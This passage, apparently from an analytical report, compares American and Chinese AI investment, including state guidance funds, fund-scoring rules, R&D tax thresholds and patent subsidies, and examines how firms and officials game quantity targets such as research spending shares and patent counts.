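| Private investment only | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private investment plus $18.4 billion of state money | $30.8 billion | 9 to 1 |
| Private investment plus $36.8 billion of state money | $49.2 billion | 6 to 1 |
| Private investment plus all $184 billion (incorrect) | $196.4 billion | 1.5 to 1 |

State money adds a lot to China's total, but the United States is still far ahead in these estimates. For China to match the United States, guidance funds would have had to put more than $270 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2025, well above the total for 2000 to 2023.

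The middle two rows may still overstate Chinese investment because of double counting. Companies that received both government and private venture money account for 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio. When both kinds of investor join the same funding round, Quid may already have included the whole deal in the private figure. If half of the $18.4 billion were already in that figure, the American lead would be about 13 to 1.

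The $184 billion is better compared with other long-run totals. From 2013 to 2025, private AI investment came to $757.3 billion in the United States and $131.8 billion in China, a ratio of almost 6 to 1. Adding the $184 billion to China's total lowers the ratio to 2.4 to 1, although the periods do not match exactly and the broad AI label inflates China's total. Leaving out state money could therefore more than double the apparent long-run gap.

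The American figure is incomplete too, because it leaves out public research spending and the much larger amount that established companies spend on AI from their own revenue. Beraja and colleagues put public research spending on AI projects at around $6 billion in the first two years of the Biden administration. Stanford HAI notes that in November 2025 Google announced $40 billion of spending on data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027. None of that spending is a venture capital round. Chinese technology companies also pay for AI from their own revenue, so neither country's private investment figure measures its total AI spending.

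A few very large deals can also determine the comparison for a given year. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than three times China's private total, so the 23-to-1 ratio partly reflects how much a handful of American laboratories raised that year.

### What the government rewards funds for

China had no national criteria for judging guidance funds until 2018, two years after the boom peaked. The NDRC then introduced a scoring system with different weights for funds that are still investing and funds that are selling their stakes.

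| Criterion | While investing | When selling |
|---|---|---|
| Policy performance | 50% | 40% |
| Management | 24% | 20% |
| Credit record | 26% | 20% |
| Financial performance | – | 20% |

"Policy performance" covered how much outside capital a fund attracted and whether it steered private money to the favoured sectors. Management included risk control and the pace of investment, and the credit score included the accuracy of a fund's reporting. Wei and colleagues object that the system did not allow for the higher risks and longer waits of early-stage investment. None of the main categories assessed technology, so a fund could score well by investing quickly in the right sector even if its companies invented nothing.

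In January 2026 the NDRC issued a new evaluation system with 13 indicators. Agreement with national policy carries 60% of the weight and support for regional development plans 30%. The favoured fields include generative AI and humanoid robots, according to Wen (2026), in *Four Departments Back New Productive Forces*. Zhang sets out how funds can earn many of the points:

| What a fund does | Points |
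|---|---|
| Puts at least 90% of its investment into priority fields | 10 |
| Puts its paid-in capital into emerging, digital and other favoured industries | Up to 10, depending on the share |
| Supports new invention patents or technical results | 0.5 each, up to 3 |
| Supports results from major national or provincial science projects | 2 |
| Supports work on "chokepoint" technologies, such as chips and basic software | 3 for one field, 5 for several |
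| Gets at least half of its paid-in capital from outside the government budget | 5 |
| Puts at least 70% into small, early-stage companies, or invests for at least five years on average | 5 |
| Has no reinvestment requirement | 3 |
| Does not make companies move their registered address | 3 |

Technology now affects the score directly, but only a little. The three rows on patents, science projects and chokepoint technologies add up to 10 points, and none involves testing whether a product outperforms its competitors. An AI company's fund could earn more points by investing in the right category than by backing a major technical advance.

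The patent rule is a mild quantity target. Each patent earns 0.5 points, whether it is important or trivial, up to a maximum of 3. Six patents are enough to reach the maximum, so a fund with dozens of companies has little reason to push them all to file more. Patents mattered to government investors long before the new rules. *Firm Innovation Signals and Government Venture Capital* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) studied Chinese venture deals from 2000 to 2016 and found that companies with more patents were more likely to attract government investors, relative to private ones.

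The larger risk is probably relabelling. A fund can earn up to 20 points for investing in priority and favoured fields, which gives managers a reason to describe a borderline investment as AI. This could inflate official totals for AI investment, for the same reason that keywords in company registrations can mislead.

Other parts of the scoring should reduce distortion. A fund loses 3 points if its reinvestment requirement is more than 1.5 times the money it provides, so the NDRC is discouraging a practice that creates unnecessary local subsidiaries. But 3 points may not matter much to a mayor who wants jobs and tax revenue. Zhu (2026) reports in *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds* that the results do affect budgets, the continuation of funds and managers' own assessments.

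Separate rules issued the same day are meant to keep every region from investing in the same industries. The NDRC's *Working Measures on the Planning and Direction of Government Investment Funds* (2026) require each province to draw up a list of priority fields suited to its own finances and industries, which it may normally change only once a year. The NDRC also encourages similar funds that overlap in one area to merge. These rules may reduce copying within a province, but they will do less to reduce it between provinces if most provinces put AI on their lists, which the national scoring encourages.

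The same measures could eventually improve the data. A new fund must register in a national system within 20 working days of receiving its first paid-in capital, so a count based on that register would leave out new funds that announce a target but never receive money. Some cities are also simplifying the chains of ownership that Beraja and colleagues had to trace. Under Jiaxing's *Measures for the Management of Government Investment Funds* (2025), sub-funds should in principle invest directly in projects and should avoid multiple layers.

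The State Council's June 2026 guidelines extend supervision of the whole private fund industry, including government funds and those of state-owned enterprises. According to Xinhua, they address illegal activity, financial risk and coordination between regulators. They may make fund records more reliable, but they do not add a way to measure technology.

Fund-size targets have also survived the reforms. In April 2026, three months after the NDRC's new rules, Dongguan's *Measures to Promote Early, Small, Hard-Technology and Long-Term Investment* (2026) set a goal of at least 10 billion yuan for the city's state-owned direct investment funds by 2028. The January rules apply to funds that use budget money, so Dongguan may be able to pursue part of this goal through state-owned enterprises outside those rules.

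## What state backing reveals about a firm

Fund totals show roughly how much the state has spent on AI, but not which companies are any good. A government fund's decision to buy a stake in a particular company is more useful if the people who made it knew something that outsiders didn't.

The best case for treating state backing as a good sign comes from Beraja and colleagues, who compared AI companies that had government money, private venture money or neither. They counted each company's AI software products before its first investment and again at the end of 2023. For companies that never raised venture money, they took the first count in the third year after founding, when a first investment typically arrives.

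| Difference from AI companies with no venture funding | Government funds | Private funds |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the first investment | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Software products by the end of 2023 | +6.3 | +14.4 |
| Growth in software products since the investment | +507 percentage points | +380 percentage points |

The last two rows adjust for each company's age and earlier software. Government funds chose companies with much thinner records than private funds did, and those companies then grew faster. Beraja and colleagues argue that this doesn't fit the view that officials waste the money or give it to friends, since badly chosen companies should have stagnated.

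Local knowledge may be part of the explanation. Companies with a government investor from their own region had about as much software at the time of investment as those with a government investor from elsewhere. By 2023 the locally backed companies had 1.7 more products, compared with an average of 19.5 for all government-backed AI companies. Local officials may know which founders are competent, or they may help the companies they have chosen. The advantage isn't unique to state investment, since it was larger for companies with local private investors, at 4.8 products on an average of 24.1.

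### Fast growth from a small base

A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from 10 to 30 grows by only 200% despite adding four times as many products. An average of these percentages therefore depends heavily on companies that started with very few products, and government funds chose more of those companies.

The government-backed group's lead in the table's growth rates disappears in rough averages that don't adjust for company age and earlier software. On those averages, government-backed companies went from about 1.8 products to 8.3, a factor of 4.6, and privately backed companies went from about 3.8 to 18.5, a factor of 4.9.

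Readers can easily miss that total output was not higher. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a policy brief from a research centre on China's economy, lists the faster growth among its main points and mentions total output only later, in brackets.

State backing is still informative, but what it reveals about a company depends on which companies it is compared with. Most companies with an AI keyword in their registration have produced little or no software, so having a government investor distinguishes a company from most of that group. Among companies that have already raised venture money, a government investor is a weaker sign of AI capability than a private one.

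### Choosing good companies or making them

Government funds may have chosen companies that were going to grow anyway, or they may have caused the growth. The difference is largely irrelevant to an outsider who only wants to know whether a company is capable, because state backing would correlate with capability in both cases. But a forecaster needs to know which explanation is right to predict what a larger fund would achieve. If funds mainly choose companies that would have grown anyway, doubling their money will push them towards worse companies. If they mainly help companies improve, more money could produce more capability.

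Beraja and colleagues call their findings descriptive, and their data can't show whether state backing causes companies to produce more software. They compare companies of similar age, founding year, province and earlier software output, but those companies can still differ in other ways. Suppose a company wins a city contract for traffic cameras, and the contract attracts investment from a government fund. The company then writes ten programs to fulfil the contract. It would have written them without the fund, but the comparison would include them in the apparent effect of state backing.

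A stronger test would compare companies that a fund narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected. That would require the funds' internal scores, which commercial databases don't include.

Studies also disagree about what government investors look for. Cheng and colleagues found that government investors prefer more mature companies with larger registered capital than private investors do, and put more emphasis on manufacturing. Chen, Li and colleagues found that patents attracted government investors. An established equipment maker with many patents and little AI software would fit all of these findings, but it would be poor evidence of progress in advanced AI.

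### When private investors follow

Among AI companies with both government and private investors, 71% received the government money first. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as information, so the two investments may not be independent judgments of the company.

Suppose an analyst thinks a company has a one-in-five chance of having strong technology, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that strong companies are three times as likely as weak ones to attract a government fund. News of a government investment then triples the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. If a private investor also invests, how much that should change the analyst's estimate depends on how the investor reached its decision.

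If a private investor runs its own tests and is just as good at judging companies, its investment triples the odds again, to 9 to 4, or 69%. But an investor that copies the government will back the weak companies the government has chosen as readily as the strong ones, so its investment leaves the probability at 43%.

Most real investors probably fall somewhere in between. The third and fourth rows below describe one who relies partly on the government's choice, backing 60% of the strong companies the government has chosen and 40% of the weak ones.

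| What the private investor does | Odds | Probability of strong technology |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently, then invests | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Copies the government | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| Relies partly on the government, then invests | 4.5 to 4 | 53% |
| Relies partly on the government, then declines | 2 to 4 | 33% |

The error grows with the number of investors. An analyst who treats one government fund and two copiers as three independent judgements would reach odds of 27 to 4, or 87%, when the correct probability is 43%. The last row is also hard to use because investment databases record deals but not refusals.

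Beraja and colleagues provide some evidence of how much private investors copy government funds. They studied 6,679 AI companies that received government money before any private money, 53% of which later attracted a private investor. Direct investment by a hometown government raised the chance of a private follow-up by 21 percentage points, compared with companies that an out-of-town government had backed only indirectly, through another fund. Direct investment by an out-of-town government raised it by 17 points. The government fund chooses the company when it invests directly, so private investors seem to respond to that choice more than to the money.

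The increase from direct hometown investment was 23 points for companies with below-average software output and 14 points for the rest. Private investors therefore seem to rely most on the government's choice when they have little other evidence about a company. If so, the private investment that follows is least independent for the companies where outsiders most need independent confirmation.

Private investors may also follow government funds into a company for reasons that have little to do with technology. Beraja and colleagues suggest that government funds are good at finding companies that fit current or expected policy, and they accept that political connections could play a role. A company with connections in the city government may get permits and contracts more easily, which makes it a better investment without improving its models.

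### Who wants government money?

State backing also depends on who accepts the money. If the best companies and fund managers prefer private investors, the state will have to choose from the rest.

Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, tested this preference in a field experiment with managers of venture and private-equity funds. In late 2019 they worked with Zero2IPO to survey 1,600 fund management firms, of which 688 responded. Each respondent read descriptions of 20 hypothetical investors and rated, from 1 to 10, how interested the firm would be in taking each investor's money, assuming the investor was already willing.

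Colonnelli and colleagues randomly varied the descriptions of investors, including their size, location and ties to the government. This matters because real government investors tend to be larger than private ones, so a manager's actual choices can't show whether government ties or the size of the cheque attracted them. Respondents had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

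On average, government ties lowered an investor's rating by 0.11 points. That is a small effect, since the average rating was 6.4 and ratings commonly varied by two points in either direction. Colonnelli and colleagues calculate that a typical manager would give up nearly $70 million of potential investment to avoid government ties, but this figure is large mainly because managers cared so little about an investor's size. Having already put at least 1 billion yuan into such funds raised an investor's rating by only 0.15 points.

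The average also hides large differences:

- **Level of government.** Ties to the central government cost an investor 0.33 points and provincial ties 0.11. Managers showed no measurable aversion to local governments.
- **Ownership of the manager.** Private firms marked government investors down by 0.17 points, while firms that were partly state-owned didn't mark them down at all.
- **Performance.** The aversion was strongest among the private firms with the best results.

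In a 2021 follow-up survey of 361 of the firms, managers most often named interference in investment decisions as the main drawback of government investors and support from local government as the main advantage. That support may explain why local investors did better in the experiment.

Actual partnerships match these preferences. Government investors and partly state-owned managers paired up 1.6 times as often as expected by chance. Those managers also reported lower returns, typically 23% a year compared with 31% for private ones. Critics may read this pairing as favouritism, but Colonnelli and colleagues point out that it could also arise because the best private managers turn the government down.

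State money therefore probably reaches start-ups through somewhat weaker managers, who may choose weaker companies. The experiment doesn't show how founders feel about government investors. A founder who needs permits, for instance, may welcome a city fund.

The market has also changed since 2019, and nearly all new capital now comes from state-affiliated investors, so a manager who dislikes government money has few alternatives. If nearly all companies, strong and weak, have some state money, its presence no longer helps to tell them apart. A finding that state-backed companies were better or worse than others before 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to companies funded today.

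In a matching experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues, 312 investors rated hypothetical fund managers. Already having government investors raised a manager's rating by 0.65 points, about four times the effect of a record of high returns. Government work experience also raised ratings, while industry experience had no measurable effect. The experiment didn't involve start-ups, but it supports the idea that government money attracts other money whether or not the recipient performs well.

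### A tax cut for research spending

Companies can also seek state support by meeting published conditions. The largest such programme is the high-tech tax status known as InnoCom, which cuts a company's income tax rate from 25% to 15%. To qualify, a company must spend a minimum share of its sales on research and development. The rules that took effect in 2008 set the minimum at 3% for companies with sales above 200 million yuan, 4% for those between 50 and 200 million, and 6% for smaller ones.

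Narrowly missing the research spending threshold can cost a company a lot in tax. A company with sales of 300 million yuan needs to report 9 million yuan of research. If it has spent 8 million and makes a profit of 30 million, reporting another million would save it 3 million yuan in tax each year. It could reach the threshold by hiring engineers or by reclassifying a million yuan of business travel and office equipment as research.

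Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, looked for both responses in the tax records of Chinese manufacturers from 2008 to 2011. Far more companies than expected reported research spending at or just above the minimum. Small companies clustered only at 6%, medium ones only at 4% and large ones only at 3%, so each group responded to its own threshold. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster before 2008 because they already paid low tax rates, but they began to cluster at 3% after a reform removed those rates.

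Chen, Liu and colleagues drew a smooth curve through the companies far from the threshold and used it to predict how much research those near it would have reported without the programme. They estimated that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25% among large companies near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones.

Some of this increase existed only on paper. Chinese accounting rules classify research as an administrative expense, so companies can easily move other administrative costs into it. These other costs fell suddenly at the threshold, by 0.8% of sales among large companies, or about a quarter of the research they needed to report. Some companies may have been correcting an earlier failure to record real research, but the sudden drop at each group's own threshold makes relabelling more likely.

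Chen, Liu and colleagues then used a model of companies' choices to estimate that relabelled expenses made up 24.2% of the research that qualifying companies reported. Relabelling must account for a larger share of the increase, because these companies were already doing some research. In the model, the median company that joined the programme raised its real research by 16.4%. If it now reports 100 yuan of research, about 76 yuan is real, up from 65 before the programme. Reported research has therefore risen by 35 yuan, of which 24 yuan, or roughly 70%, is relabelled. The share ranges from 59% to 77% across the larger and smaller real increases that the model gives for other companies. These shares are rough because they apply the average amount of relabelling to every company.

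The tax status is still informative about a company, despite the relabelling. Companies that joined the programme were 13.5% more productive than those that could have joined but stayed out, and most of their reported research was real. But half of the large companies that could have raised their spending to qualify in 2011 did not, so lacking the status is weak evidence against a company.

Reported research spending is most doubtful when it is just above a qualifying threshold. An automation supplier that reports spending 3.1% of its revenue on research might need to relabel other expenses to qualify, while a model developer that spends a third of its revenue on research would not. A broad definition of AI would include both firms in the same total.

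### Buying patents to qualify

The same tax status also depends on intellectual property, which companies can buy. In *Losses from Trade*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how officials in one large city scored applicants after the 2008 reform. A company needed 70 out of 100 points, and patents and other registered rights could provide up to 30. One invention patent or six lesser rights was enough for the top grade for that part of the score.

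In the first year of the new rules, companies clustered at exactly six rights, which they had not done the year before. Companies that started with fewer than six then added rights faster than those that already had enough. At first they relied mainly on patents from other owners, and from 2009 they also developed more of their own.

Officials gave companies as much credit for patents they had bought as for patents they had developed themselves. Their scores were also unrelated to how often other inventors later cited a company's patents, or to whether the owner kept paying to renew them. Wei, Xu and colleagues conclude that the officials could count patents but could not judge their quality.

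Even good patents may not show that the company holding them is inventive. Suppose a university laboratory sells six image-recognition patents to a company that makes security doors. The company now looks like an AI innovator, although its engineers invented none of the technology. Checking who first applied for each patent would reveal the purchase.

*Mild Government Failure* (2023), a later version of the study, estimates that the programme returned 19.7% less to society than it cost, but would have returned 7.8% more than it cost if officials had been able to judge quality. By this estimate, the main problem was that officials rewarded a number they couldn't check.

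The scoring rules also raise doubts about the software counts that Beraja and colleagues used. A registered software copyright earns the same credit as a lesser patent, so companies have a reason to register software even if nobody needs it. The tax status lasts three years, and only rights from the previous three years count. A company that relied on software alone would need six new registrations for each application, or 18 over nine years, which is close to the average of 19.5 products among government-backed AI companies.

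Their software may still have value. Beraja and colleagues counted only AI products, which leaves less room for filler, and a company can substitute one invention patent for six software registrations. Privately backed companies can also claim the reward, so it should affect their comparison with state-backed companies less than the comparison between funded and unfunded companies, since many unfunded companies may never apply. Some of the large gap between funded and unfunded companies could therefore exist because funded companies are better at paperwork.

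### More patents, but what else?

If subsidies make companies more capable, the gains should eventually appear in results that are harder to produce on demand. *Do Innovation Subsidies Make Chinese Firms More Innovative?* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) looked for these gains in a survey of manufacturers in Guangdong and Hubei provinces from 2015 and 2016. It compared companies that received any of four technology subsidies with companies that received none.

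Subsidised companies had more Chinese patents and were more likely to launch new products. They did not clearly have more foreign patents, which are usually of higher quality. They were not more profitable, did not have larger market shares, and did no better on most measures of productivity. Cheng, Fan and colleagues conclude that the subsidies encourage small improvements rather than major advances.

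In the survey, state-owned companies were more likely to receive subsidies, and so were companies whose owner or chief executive sat in a people's congress or political advisory body. Holding such a seat mattered more than state ownership, even among companies with similar size, research spending and management experience. A subsidy may therefore be better evidence of a company's connections than of its technology.

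The lack of wider gains is not conclusive. Subsidised companies did have higher sales per employee, the measure of productivity that Wei, Xu and colleagues used in their own study. Research can also take years to affect profits, and a company that sells only to Chinese cities has little reason to patent abroad. Because officials favoured connected companies, the subsidies might have helped companies that would otherwise have done worse, a benefit that a simple comparison would miss.

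A recent preprint, *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation*, gives a more favourable account. It covers start-ups outside the core AI industry that raised venture capital between 2010 and 2019. It matches government-backed start-ups with similar privately backed ones, then uses difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups changed over time. The government-backed start-ups went on to file significantly more AI patents.

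This design better separates the effect of the money from the choice of company because it uses each start-up's own past as a baseline. The researchers also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the investment. However, this check can't rule out that a government fund chose a start-up because the company was about to move into AI.

Both studies found more patents, so their results are compatible, but only one looked at other outcomes. The increase in AI patents was larger in regions where the state sector is dominant, and in the later 2010s, when China had more policies to promote AI. This may be because government investors were getting better at steering start-ups towards a useful technology, or because start-ups were learning to describe ordinary inventions as AI.

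The increase was smaller in regions with more corruption, which suggests that the quality of local government affects what state backing achieves. This difference doesn't show whether the additional patents describe working technology. A better test would compare the same matched start-ups on foreign patents or on sales to customers outside the state, because a new label alone would do little to improve either.

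## What patent records show about quantity targets

China's invention patent applications rose from just over 10,000 in 1990 to about 1.5 million in 2020, or 46% of the world total. For much of that time, governments set targets for patents and paid people to apply for them. The best available estimate is that subsidies caused a little under a third of the extra growth after 2008, but more than half of the fall in the share of major inventions.

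### Two decades of targets

*Year-End Rush and Career Tournament* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the central government introduced growth targets for patents in 2001 and that provinces added their own after 2005. The larger push came in 2006 with a national campaign for "indigenous innovation", which aimed to replace foreign technology with Chinese technology. The plan for 2006 to 2020 called for China to rank among the top five countries for invention patents granted to its own nationals. Performance reviews of local officials, which already covered economic growth, began to cover innovation too.

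A national patent strategy followed in 2010, and the five-year plans from 2011 used invention patents per 10,000 people as an indicator. Local governments then set very different goals. Beijing aimed for 80 patents per 10,000 people by 2020, while Guizhou, a poor south-western province, aimed for 2.5, according to an early draft of *Haste Makes Waste?* by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022). Prud'homme counted more than 10 central targets and more than 150 provincial or city targets, most due by 2015, in *China's Government-Set Patent Targets and Performance Indicators*.

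In 2021 the government replaced the indicator with the number of "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people. The plan for 2026 to 2030 keeps the new indicator and raises the goal.

| Period | National target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2020 | Top five in the world for invention patents granted to nationals | First in the world for applications from 2011 |
| 2011–2020 | Double invention patents per million people by 2015 and quadruple them by 2020 | – |
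| 2021–2025 | 12 high-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16 |
| 2026–2030 | More than 22 high-value invention patents per 10,000 people | 16.8 by June 2026 |

### How a worthless patent can make money

Twenty-nine provincial governments subsidised patents by 2008. Beijing paid up to 2,150 yuan for an invention patent application, and Zhejiang paid 3,000 yuan for each invention patent.

An applicant gains from filing if v + s > f + d, where v is the patent's value to its owner, s is the subsidy, f is the official fee and d is the cost of writing the application. For a worthless patent v is zero, so filing is profitable whenever the subsidy exceeds the fee and writing cost combined. At Beijing's maximum rate, an applicant who copies most of the text from an earlier filing and spends 1,500 yuan in total would make a profit of 650 yuan before the application is examined.

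Splitting one invention into several patent applications multiplies the profit. The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang describes a physicist who filed a separate patent for every wave band of a radar instrument, and another applicant who tried to patent "chicken soup eyedrops".

A government can make filing worthless patents less attractive by paying only for patents that examiners grant. If examiners grant half of the applications, a subsidy of 3,000 yuan is worth 1,500 yuan on average, and the applicant in the example only breaks even. A subsidy that covers part of the cost also makes worthless patents unprofitable, but it still encourages weak ones. With a subsidy of 1,000 yuan, the same applicant would file any patent worth more than 500 yuan.

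Patents also bring rewards other than cash. A patent that helps a company qualify for the lower high-tech tax rate has value even if nobody uses the invention.

### More patents, but a smaller share of new ideas

*China's Low-Productivity Innovation Drive* (Ang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) studied whether the 2006 targets encouraged filing of this kind. It analysed 4.6 million patents filed in China from 1990 to 2014, and counted a patent as novel if it combined fields of technology that no earlier patent in China had combined. By this definition, 7.5% of invention patents were novel, as were 5% of utility models, a type of patent with a lower bar for inventiveness.

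The novel share of patents fell from 10.2% in 2006 to 3.3% in 2014, according to *The Limits of State-Led Innovation*, a summary of a talk by Ang from Penn's Center for the Study of Contemporary China. Other patents grew much faster than novel ones, which suggests that the number of novel patents was still rising. If it was, total filings must have more than tripled, and the patent count would have risen along with new ideas but greatly exaggerated their growth, as in the milder case of the earlier worked example.

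The falling share of patents that combine fields in a new way is not strong evidence of gaming by itself. It would probably have fallen somewhat even if every applicant had been honest, because a combination is new only once. With 100 fields there are only 4,950 possible pairs, and a country that files hundreds of thousands of patents a year will use them up quickly. Using finer categories or combinations of three or more fields delays this.

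Comparing cities largely avoids this problem because they all draw on the same national pool of unused combinations. Across 333 cities, more intense political competition after 2006 was associated with more patents but a smaller share of novel ones. Ang and colleagues conclude that the targets and local competition together led governments to "game the numbers" by favouring quantity.

This is a correlation, and other explanations are possible because the evidence on whether good results win promotion is mixed. The measure also misses advances within a single field. A much better way to train neural networks would not count as novel unless it combined fields that nobody in China had combined before.

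### How much of the surge did subsidies cause?

The published version of *Haste makes waste?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of economic growth to isolate the effect of subsidies. Each company in the model divides a fixed amount of research time between radical and incremental inventions. A radical invention starts a new line of technology. Incremental inventions improve on it, but each adds less than the one before.

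A subsidy per patent pays the same for radical and incremental inventions, so companies shift towards incremental ones, which are easier to produce. The shift is larger because radical inventions also need more skilled researchers, whose pay rises when every company expands its research at once.

The model's growth rate is g = δ[sλ + (1 − s)η]. Here δ is the rate of invention, s is the share of inventions that are radical, λ is the average improvement from a radical invention, and η is the average improvement from an incremental one. Subsidies raise δ, which increases growth. But they also lower s, and they lower η because more companies are making small improvements to the same technology.

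Cao and colleagues fitted the model to Chinese industrial companies in the early 2010s. They classed a patent as radical if a US patent application cited it within five years. The breakdown below is from their 2023 conference slides for *Haste Makes Waste?*, which have the same overall results as the published paper.

| Change after 2008, compared with the earlier trend | In the data | Due to subsidies in the model | Share explained |
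|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | +34.6% | +10.1% | 29% |
| Share of patents that are radical | −40.9% | −22.9% | 56% |
| Citations to incremental patents, relative to radical ones | −20.3% | −15.3% | 75% |

More than two-thirds of the surge in Chinese patents therefore had causes other than subsidies. Subsidies distorted the patent count much more as a measure of quality. In the model, they lower the share of patents that are radical from 10.4% to 8.0%. They also raise the total number of patents by 10.1%, which still leaves about 15% fewer radical patents than there would be without subsidies.

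Novel patents could still have risen over time, as Ang's results suggest. The model compares China with a hypothetical China without subsidies, and radical patents could have grown in both.

Cao and colleagues estimate that the subsidies cut annual productivity growth by 0.19 percentage points, about a tenth of the actual rate of 1.97%, and welfare by 3.31%. These figures are sensitive to the details of the model, and the 2022 draft put the welfare loss at 9.39%. The model also assumes that incremental work takes time from radical work. Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that it leaves out learning by doing, in which small inventions prepare a company for larger ones. If that effect is strong, the actual losses were smaller than estimated.

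Payments for filing patents would raise the number of applications per researcher, as would more productive research. Some analysts still treat a rise in this ratio as good news. *China Isn't Just Spending More on Innovation, It's Getting Better at Innovation* (2026), from the US think tank ITIF, reports that China's high-tech industries filed 972 patent applications per 10,000 research employees in 2005 and 3,210 in 2024.

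Even without any gaming, the increase in patents per research employee exaggerates the gain in efficiency, because much of the increase came with more spending per employee. ITIF also reports that applications per 100 million yuan of research spending rose from 46 to 62, an increase of 35%. Together, the two ratios imply that spending per research employee rose from about 211,000 yuan to 518,000 yuan.

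### Measuring patents by their text

Citations and field labels measure quality indirectly, and the text of a patent contains more information about the invention. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to convert the summary of every Chinese invention patent application from 1985 to 2019 into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "electric vehicle" scores as closer to "automobile" than to "horse carriage", although it shares no words with either.

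Boeing and colleagues averaged these lists within each narrow technology class and tracked how the average moved from year to year. They rate a patent as important if it helps explain the direction its class took next. They also adjust for other patents filed at the same time, so a patent gets little credit for merely resembling an important one.

In company records from 1998 to 2007, each additional patent in the top 2% on the importance measure was associated with 0.40% higher productivity, compared with 0.14% for a patent in the top 2% for citations. After accounting for these top patents, an additional patent of any kind had no clear link to productivity. A plain count of patents is therefore a poor guide to which companies are productive.

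Chinese patenting became less innovative over the period, in that the content of a typical patent class changed more slowly. The average patent shared its class and year with about 100 others in 2005 and roughly seven times as many in 2019. The number of breakthrough patents, the most important by this measure, kept increasing, but its growth slowed steadily from 15–20% a year in the early 2000s.

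The group of classes that includes computing did better than most. About 28% of its patents from 2000 to 2010 were in classes that later became more innovative, compared with 10% for transport and 2% for mining. But most of the computing group's patents were in classes that became less innovative.

Targets can't fully explain the slowdown, because Boeing and colleagues found similar trends in the United States. By this measure, China in 2010 was about as innovative as the United States had been in the mid-1990s. Some of the decline may be normal as a patent system grows and its technologies mature.

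### The year-end rush

Annual targets should also affect when people file. An official who is short of the target in October has two months left to find more patents, and the easiest ones to find are likely to be weak.

Zhen Sun and colleagues found in a 2021 *Nature Biotechnology* article that later patents cited applications from the end of the year less often than those from other months. The gap widened after 2000, when patents became part of state planning. One of the researchers summarises the findings in China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021).

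Chen, Dai and colleagues argue that competition between cities is the main cause of the year-end surge in patent filings, and that targets only make it worse. Using data from 1985 to 2019, they ranked cities within each province by patent applications up to September. The further behind a city was, the more its filings surged at the end of the year. The surge predated the targets and continued in cities that had already met theirs.

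Their data also suggest that officials' wishes reach inventors through patent agencies, which prepare applications for a fee. The agencies handled a larger share of filings in November and December. Their filings were of lower quality than other filings in those months, but not in the rest of the year. One of the researchers received an advertisement from an agency offering a "bulk rate discount" for the year-end rush.

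South Korea also has a year-end surge in patent applications, though it has no national growth target for patents. A surge alone is therefore weak evidence that officials are gaming a target, since companies may be finishing projects or using up their budgets. The drop in quality is stronger evidence, because delaying a good application from October to December would not make it worse.

Slow examination helps explain why officials count applications. Invention patents in this data took an average of 966 days to be granted, more than two and a half years. Because officials' postings are short, a mayor would get little credit for grants from applications filed in the second half of a term.

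### What happened when the subsidies ended

In January 2021 China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), decided to end subsidies for patent applications. Subsidies for granted patents were due to end by 2025. If the subsidies had been producing worthless patents, patent numbers should have fallen afterwards, especially for the types that are easiest to obtain.

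Grants fell in 2025. The table combines half-year figures from Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Chinese Invention Patent Grants Down Almost 29% in First Half of 2025* (2025) with annual figures from National Law Review's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other figures, so it is approximate.

| Type of patent | Grants, first half of 2025 | Change on a year earlier | Grants, all of 2025 | Change on 2024 | Implied change, second half |
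|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | 394,462 | −29% | 972,000 | −7% | +17% |
| Utility model | 756,682 | −22% | 1,461,000 | −27% | −32% |
| Design | 314,457 | +3% | 666,000 | Small increase | – |

The fall in invention patents looks more like a change in the timing of examiners' decisions than a response to subsidies. Grants dropped by more than a quarter in the first half of the year and recovered strongly in the second. Most patents granted in 2025 also came from applications filed around 2022, so the end of a subsidy in 2025 could have affected them only if applicants had expected it.

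Utility models fit the prediction better. They are the easier type to obtain, and grants have fallen every year since 2021. But CNIPA also began to check utility models for obvious lack of inventiveness, which would reduce grants even if applicants didn't change what they filed. It was cracking down on "irregular" applications at the same time, and China's economy was slowing.

Applications would provide a better test than grants because they don't depend on examiners. The available figures show no collapse. Applicants filed about 5.2 million applications for all three types of patent in 2020, and CNIPA forecast more than 5 million in its 2025 budget. Outsiders may find such forecasts harder to check in future. Xinhua's *From Volume to Value* (2026) notes that China released less annual data on patent quantity in early 2026 than in previous years.

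Irregular applications made up roughly 10% of filings in 2025, or about half a million if the forecast was right. These are applications that break the principle of good faith, such as copied or fabricated ones. The figure counts only those the patent office caught, so better detection could raise it. It also leaves out honest applications for trivial ideas.

The end of cash subsidies could not fully test the effect of rewards, because other rewards remained. In January 2026, CNIPA officials said they were still working towards fully eliminating local subsidies. Nine government departments have said that patent counts should not be the main criterion for certifying companies or promoting staff, which still allows counts to be a secondary criterion. Guidance funds can also earn points for new invention patents.

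The evidence from 2025 is therefore consistent with subsidies having inflated the number of utility models, but it can't separate the effect of ending subsidies from that of stricter examination. Researchers could better separate the two by comparing provinces that ended their payments in different years, since national examination rules changed for all of them at once.

### Can "high-value" patents be gamed too?

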